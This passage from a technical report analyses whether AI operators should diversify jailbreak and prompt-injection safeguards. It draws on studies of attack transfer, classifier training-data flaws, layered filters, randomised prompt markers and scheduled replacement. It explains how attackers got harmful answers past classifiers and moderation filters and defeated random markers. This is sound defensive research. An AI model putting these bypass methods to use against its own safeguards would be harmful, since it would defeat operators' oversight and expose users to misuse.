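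If Q is a random rotation and each network uses H internal numbers, the average size of the strongest attack's effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first. With 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on these models more like a change to the internal numbers than like text. Their text attacks on two models of this kind transferred to others, but success rates ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model.

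Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report image jailbreaks that transfer strongly between models in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They say that earlier image attacks failed to transfer because they fitted a single model too closely. The 2024 result therefore reflects the attack methods of that year, and an operator who finds no transfer between two systems should repeat the test when better methods appear.

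Large differences between companies are the other main evidence against a single shared weakness. In the second competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, while Gemini failed in all of them. General ability explained little of this difference. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded on Kimi only 4.8% of the time. The time the UK AI Security Institute took to break systems also differed tenfold between companies.

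One company's models resist attacks much better than the rest, which couldn't happen if all language models had the same unavoidable flaws. This difference shows that a company's own training can remove many weaknesses that its competitors' models still have. Models may still share some weaknesses, since the few attacks that beat the best model usually beat the others too.

### Classifiers with the same flaw in their training data

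Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because safeguards trained into the model can inherit its weaknesses. These classifiers help only if they fail on different inputs than the model does, and there is much less evidence about where classifiers fail than about where models fail.

The best evidence comes from *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026), an audit of two widely used datasets for training classifiers that judge a model's answers. In both, answers to harmful prompts were almost always labelled "harmless" if they had one common, superficial feature. This was true of all 10,651 such answers in WildGuardMix and all but 114 of 19,750 in GR-Train. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat the feature itself as proof that an answer is safe.

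The researchers then added short text with that feature to harmful answers, without changing the harmful content. They tested nine classifiers from six families. For each classifier, the table gives the share of 282 harmful answers that it caught before the change but missed after at least one of three versions of the change.

| Training data | Classifier | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two unbalanced collections | WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 37.7% |
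| | GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 21.7% |
| | GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 16.0% |
| Not disclosed | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 18.1% |
| | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.4% |
| | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 8.9% |
| | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 6.0% |
| A collection with more varied safe answers | Nemotron safety guard, 8 billion | 5.6% |
| | Nemotron reasoning guard, 4 billion | 4.9% |

WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful answers before the change. An attacker who could choose among the three versions would have reduced that to 29.7%. Adding unrelated text instead caused almost no new misses (0.7%), so the feature, rather than the extra length, caused the drop. Unrelated text hurt the two Nemotron classifiers nearly as much as the feature did, which means they had hardly learned the false lesson.

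The imbalance probably comes from a common way of building such collections, in which developers have a model with refusal training write the harmless answers and an unrestricted model write the harmful ones. The labels therefore correlate with the two models' writing habits. Any team that uses this method could reproduce the flaw without copying another team's data. An operator who ran WildGuard and GuardReasoner in series would appear to have two different filters, but both learned from data with the same defect.

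The link to training data is persuasive but not certain. The two least affected classifiers share a data source, but they also both belong to the Nemotron line, and smaller classifiers generally did worse than larger ones from the same family. Feng and colleagues say only that the ranking is consistent with their explanation. They also showed that the flaw can be repaired. Switching off a small part of seven of the classifiers cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

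These failure rates describe each classifier separately, so we cannot calculate ρ from them. Two classifiers with the same flaw might miss mostly the same answers or mostly different ones. The audit also covered only classifiers that anyone can download, not the ones Anthropic and OpenAI run in their own products.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. This study doesn't provide a value for ρ either, although the 60% figure looks like one. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs.

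The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not belong in the joint miss formula, because ρ depends on how often both are wrong at once. The measure is also meaningless for filters that can only allow or block, since two filters that both wrongly allow a prompt always agree.

The study is only an analogy here, but it gives reason to doubt that buying from two suppliers produces independent errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. They also found that a model acting as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. A tester who uses an automated judge should therefore choose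 one from a different family than the safeguard.

Two classifiers can also miss quite different prompts and still be vulnerable to the same attack method. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack beat both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, but it searched for attacks on each one separately. A transfer table might show that attacks found on one rarely work on the other, and the classifiers' misses on a fixed set of prompts might have a correlation near zero, yet anyone with the program could defeat both systems. To detect this shared weakness, testers have to run the same method from scratch on each system, with the same budget, as well as replay attacks from one system on the other.

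## Deciding whether to vary the defences

If attackers can study one safeguard and share what they learn, using several should make their work harder. An operator can vary its defences in four ways. It can layer different safeguards in series within one system. It can give customers different safeguards, so that a jailbreak for one customer's system may fail on another's. It can randomise a safeguard so that it changes unpredictably between requests. Finally, it can replace safeguards on a fixed schedule, even if it knows of no successful attack on the current one.

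| Choice | What the attacker must redo | Extra computing | Upkeep | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Find an attack that passes every layer | Each layer adds its own | Test every layer, then the whole system | Up to the sum of the layers' rates, sometimes more |
| Different safeguards for different customers | Search again for each safeguard, unless the attack transfers | None per request | Train, test and repair each safeguard | Average of the safeguards, but unequal between customers |
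| Randomising | Retry, or find an attack that works on most variants | Almost none for random markers, several times as much for repeated answers | Test all the variants | Average of the variants, and the same prompt may pass one day and not the next |
| Scheduled replacement | Start again after each change, unless the old attack still works | Little per request | Build and test new safeguards continually | New errors with each replacement |

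### What extra layers add

Separate safeguards may not fail independently, and evidence for this predates chatbots. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), found that independently written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about neural networks. An attacker who adapted to the defences beat three combinations of them, including two whose parts had been chosen to work well together.

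Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published attack methods on seven language models, checking the prompts and answers with six filters, one at a time. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, but one of the most effective filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt in a comparison set. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught most attacks, but it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts and cost about a cent per conversation. At that price, screening 100 million conversations a day would cost almost $1 million daily.

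Xin and colleagues also modified one automated attack to get the answers it obtained past OpenAI's moderation filter. The original attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter and 28.4% with the filter in place, while the modified version succeeded 88.3% of the time against the filter. They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking. In this experiment, though, the average search grew only from 2.0 rounds to 3.4, which would hardly trouble an attacker who has automated the process. Attacks designed for layered systems can succeed where other attacks fail completely.

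*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a whole stack. The study put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak refusal training. They included an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier, two probes, a filter for unusual text and an instruction that encourages the model to refuse. An adaptive search program then attacked each configuration with 100 harmful requests, three times.

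| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Adding the other six safeguards lowered it further by too little to distinguish from chance, while refusals of harmless prompts more than tripled. These prompts resemble harmful ones, so refusal rates on ordinary traffic would be lower. Without the classifier, the six together stopped somewhat more attacks than the best of them alone, which let through 65%. But in the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, adding a second safeguard to the stronger one brought no improvement.

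Testing each safeguard separately would have led an operator to underestimate both kinds of error. From those results, the operator would have expected the six-layer stack to let through 47% of attacks and the seven-layer stack to refuse 60% of the harmless prompts. The actual rates were 57% and 83%.

False alarms are easier to predict for filters that only allow or block. Three filters that each block 0.1% of harmless prompts will together block between 0.1% (if they all block the same ones) and 0.3% (if they never overlap). On a service with 100 million prompts a day, that is 100,000 to 300,000 harmless prompts. Safeguards that alter the prompt or the answer can push the total above the sum of their individual rates. The seven-layer stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused.

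An operator can't get the correlation for the joint miss formula from separate adaptive tests either, because each filter then faces prompts written to beat that filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which harmful requests eventually got past each safeguard. For pairs that did not include the classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the apparent overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others.

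These results do not show that one good classifier is enough. A second attack program, which rewrote requests in response to the model's replies, got 19% of them past the classifier, compared with 3% for the first program, and needed only about a thirtieth as many attempts. An operator who removed all the other layers after the first test would have relied entirely on a safeguard that failed more often against the second program. The tested defences also protected a small, old model, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how well leading companies' products would resist these attacks.

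Two or three well-chosen layers may provide most of the benefit. Luo and Han (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, 2026) tested combinations of safeguards on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two filters cut attack success by 85–90% and blocked 1.2% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Six safeguards together cut it by 96–100%, but blocked about 8% of those prompts and needed six times as much memory. They chose attacks that worked on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the combinations, so both sets of reductions are probably overestimates.

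The choice of layers matters as well as the number. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) reports that combining methods that make a model generally more inclined to refuse improved safety but made the model less helpful. Helpfulness was better preserved when the combined methods helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

A layer can be useful because it works in an entirely different way from the others. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of a model that held secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This approach is hard to extend to misuse because a program can search an answer for a known password, but no equally simple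 rule can identify instructions for making a weapon.

### Which layer did the refusing

When a filtered chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from either the filter or the model. Most published results count both kinds of refusal together, so an operator can pay for a filter that does very little.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. Their filter, WildGuard, returned a fixed message whenever it blocked a prompt, and the model never received that prompt. The researchers could therefore count the filter's blocks exactly, and then count the model's refusals among the prompts that remained:

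filter's share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

They used the same filter in front of two open-weight models that accept both text and images.

| What the filter received | Filter blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harmless text, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
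| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can occur only in testing, because a deployed filter receives only the disguised request. Benchmark files often store the plain request beside the disguised one, and testing software may pass the wrong version to the filter. Zhang and colleagues found that this mistake made the filter look three to six times as effective as it was. The filter cut attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when given the disguised requests, but appeared to cut it by 38 to 59 points when given the plain ones.

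A filter that accounts for a small share of refusals may still be useful, because it may stop the few prompts that the model would have answered. To find out, an operator has to run the same attacks with the filter on and off. Counting blocks separately from refusals is still worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and immediately reveals a filter that never blocks anything.

### Randomising a safeguard

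Randomising a defence is meant to stop an attacker from using what they learn from one request on the next. Most recent tests of randomised defences concern prompt injection. An assistant that summarises an email receives the developer's instructions and the email in a single prompt, with markers showing where the email begins and ends. An attacker who knows the markers can pass off text planted in the email as instructions.

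Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, drew the markers at random from a list for every request. If the list has n pairs of markers, and an attack with the wrong guess still succeeds with probability p, then an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability:

1/n + p(n − 1)/n

With 100 pairs of markers and p = 5%, the attacker succeeds 5.95% of the time. Lengthening the list to 1,000 pairs only lowers this to 5.1%, because most successes do not depend on guessing the pair. Wang and colleagues tested 1,200 known attacks and measured success rates from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama 3. The method added only 0.06 milliseconds per request. But an attacker can keep guessing, and with the 84 pairs used in the study, 100 guesses have a 70% chance of including a correct one.

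In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list with new markers for every request, so a leaked marker is useless afterwards. On Llama 3.3, one attack's success rate fell from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance. The attacks were fixed texts and no markers leaked in these runs, so the improvement on Llama cannot have come from preventing the reuse of leaked markers. The new markers may have been clearer to that model.

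Random values can also lose their effect once an attacker discovers them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this with data that assistants read while working. On web pages, attacks succeeded 60–100% of the time when the attacker guessed the random value correctly and never when the guess was wrong. For data stored as simple lists of names and values, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time even with a correct guess.

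One of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack provides the clearest test against an adaptive attacker. It makes four copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, has the model respond to all four and goes with the majority. On Vicuna, this reduced the success of a fixed attack text from 32% to 5%. When the search program looked for prompts that would survive the random changes, the safeguard reduced success only from 74% to 65%. On Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, it gave no benefit against adaptive prompts. The method also takes about four times as much computing because the model has to answer every copy.

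An operator could instead pick a whole model or filter at random for each request. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) cites a 2023 method of this kind that cut attack success from 37.5% to 0%, but that figure is a poor guide when an attacker can retry. Suppose an operator chooses among five filters, and a jailbreak works on only one of them. The jailbreak has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, but an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the operator layered all five filters, the other four would still block it.

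Random defences have a better record in physical security. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes mathematical models in which a defender randomises patrols and an attacker, who knows the odds, picks one target. Los Angeles International Airport has used such models to schedule its patrols. An intruder who meets a patrol is usually caught, but a jailbreaker can resend a prompt that a filter has blocked. Randomising a safeguard therefore helps much more if the operator also closes accounts after repeated blocks.

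### Replacing a safeguard on a schedule

Companies usually change a safeguard when they release a new model or learn of a bypass. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes current defences as largely static, although new jailbreak variants appear almost daily. No one appears to have published a test of a misuse safeguard that an operator replaces on a fixed schedule while attackers adapt.

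A simple calculation shows what such a schedule might achieve. Suppose attackers take W days on average to break a safeguard, a break lasts until the next replacement, and each replacement is equally strong and immune to old jailbreaks. If the operator replaces it every R days, the share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is:

1 − (W/R)(1 − e^(−R/W))

| Time between replacements | Share of time broken if a break takes 25 days | If a break takes 2.5 days |
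|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13% | 66% |
| 30 days | 42% | 92% |
| 90 days | 73% | 97% |

Replacement works only if it happens faster than attackers can find breaks. If a safeguard lasts 25 days and the operator repairs every break within ten days, the safeguard would be broken 29% of the time. That is better than monthly replacement and requires no work while the safeguard holds. But an operator can only repair the breaks it discovers. The main advantage of scheduled replacement is that it also ends breaks nobody has noticed.

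Old jailbreaks may still work after an operator replaces a defence, because a replacement trained on the same data may learn the same mistakes. A replacement that is too different may lose protection that the old defence had gained from earlier repairs. Even ordinary updates can weaken existing protection. After learning new jailbreaks, the filter in *AdaptiveGuard* scored 85% on the kinds of prompt it originally handled, and LlamaGuard scored 80%. These are F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms.

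Upkeep is the largest burden of varying the defences. A company that needs several weeks to build and check a classifier cannot replace it weekly without several teams or a stock of prepared classifiers. Changing the model's settings or the software around it takes less work. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that making such changes periodically takes extra computing and may make performance drift.

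### When attackers can choose their target

Giving customers different safeguards helps most when an attacker cannot choose whose system to attack. Suppose someone plants malicious text on a public web page for other people's AI assistants to read. If five safeguards each protect a fifth of the users, an attack that breaks one of them reaches only a fifth of the potential victims, instead of all of them, as it would with a single shared safeguard.

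The table below gives the expected share of users an attacker can reach. In the first two cases, each safeguard takes an average of 500 hours to break. The attacker works on the five different safeguards one after another, and a break in one does not work on the rest. The last column is for a single safeguard five times as hard to break.

| Hours of attack | One shared safeguard | Five different safeguards | One shared safeguard, five times as hard to break |
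|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 63% | 20% | 18% |
| 2,500 | 99% | 82% | 63% |

Varying the defences helps less when attacks transfer between them. If five safeguards each protect a fifth of users, and a break in one has a probability t of working on each of the others, the break reaches 1/5 + 4t/5 of users on average. At the 12% transfer rate that Jain and colleagues measured, that would be 30% of users. At the 44–81% that Dziemian and colleagues found for attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.5, it would be 55–85%.

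Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime, by contrast, can choose the provider. In Luo and Han's tests, one automated attack got answers to 12% of harmful requests from Claude Sonnet 4, 87% from GPT-4o and 95% from GPT-3.5. An attacker who needs only one of these models to answer will pick the one with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the task, so the average strength of the providers' safeguards is irrelevant.

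A company that assigns its own customers to different safeguards can run into the same problem. If it assigns new accounts to five safeguards at random, an attacker with a jailbreak for one of them needs to open five accounts on average to reach it. Checking customers' identities would make this harder. An attacker can also aim planted text at a particular victim, such as a company whose assistant they have identified. They then need to break only that company's safeguard, so it isn't protected by other companies using different ones.

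Whether to vary the defences also depends on the type of harm. Suppose users are split among five safeguards, each with an independent 10% chance of breaking this month. The expected share of users affected is 10%, the same as with one shared safeguard that has a 10% chance of breaking. But the chance that at least one safeguard breaks rises to 41%, while the chance that all of them break falls to one in 100,000. Varying the safeguards is therefore valuable when harm grows with the number of victims, as with stolen passwords, because it makes a simultaneous failure less likely. It increases the risk when one dangerous answer is enough, as with a biological weapon, because attackers need to break only one of the five.

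### The case for one shared safeguard

When all customers share one safeguard, a single repair protects everyone. A company that runs five has to test every reported jailbreak on all of them and may have to build several repairs. Customers whose safeguard is repaired last stay exposed for longer, and fewer people understand each safeguard well.

Concentrating the work may also produce a stronger defence. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a mathematical model in which a defender repeatedly looks for attacks and repairs them. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works, and later updates never undo a repair. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most:

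N(1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, about 200 rounds are enough to repair all of them with 95% confidence. If the company divides the same testing effort among five safeguards, and the chance of finding each attack falls to 1% per round, every safeguard needs about 990 rounds.

Real safeguards do not fully meet these conditions, because updates sometimes undo earlier repairs and new abilities make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the number of possible attacks keeps growing, a defender can eventually block each one and still be open to some attack at every moment. Their model supports putting all the testing into one safeguard, though that safeguard may never be finished.

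In the planted-text example, a shared safeguard protects at least as many users on average as five separate ones if it is about five times as hard to break as each of them. Nobody has measured whether combining five teams' work would make a safeguard that strong. But the UK AI Security Institute attributed the tenfold difference in how long companies' safeguards took to break mainly to the work each company had done on its defences, so a fivefold gain is plausible, at least for a company whose present safeguard is weak.

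When attackers can choose their target, a shared safeguard protects better than five separate ones as long as it is stronger than the weakest of the five. To stop jailbreaks, a company will therefore usually do better to improve one system, with a few layers that testers have attacked together, than to maintain several. Separate safeguards are easier to justify for assistants that read other people's text, provided that attacks on one safeguard rarely work on the others. These assistants can use random markers in either case, because the markers add so little overhead.

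A company can get some of the benefit of variety without deploying a second safeguard to customers. It can train a spare classifier on different data and keep it private so that attackers can't study it. The spare could double as the second detector that monitoring needs, and the company could switch to it quickly after a serious break. The spare needs its own training and regular testing, but it blocks no harmless prompts until the company deploys it.
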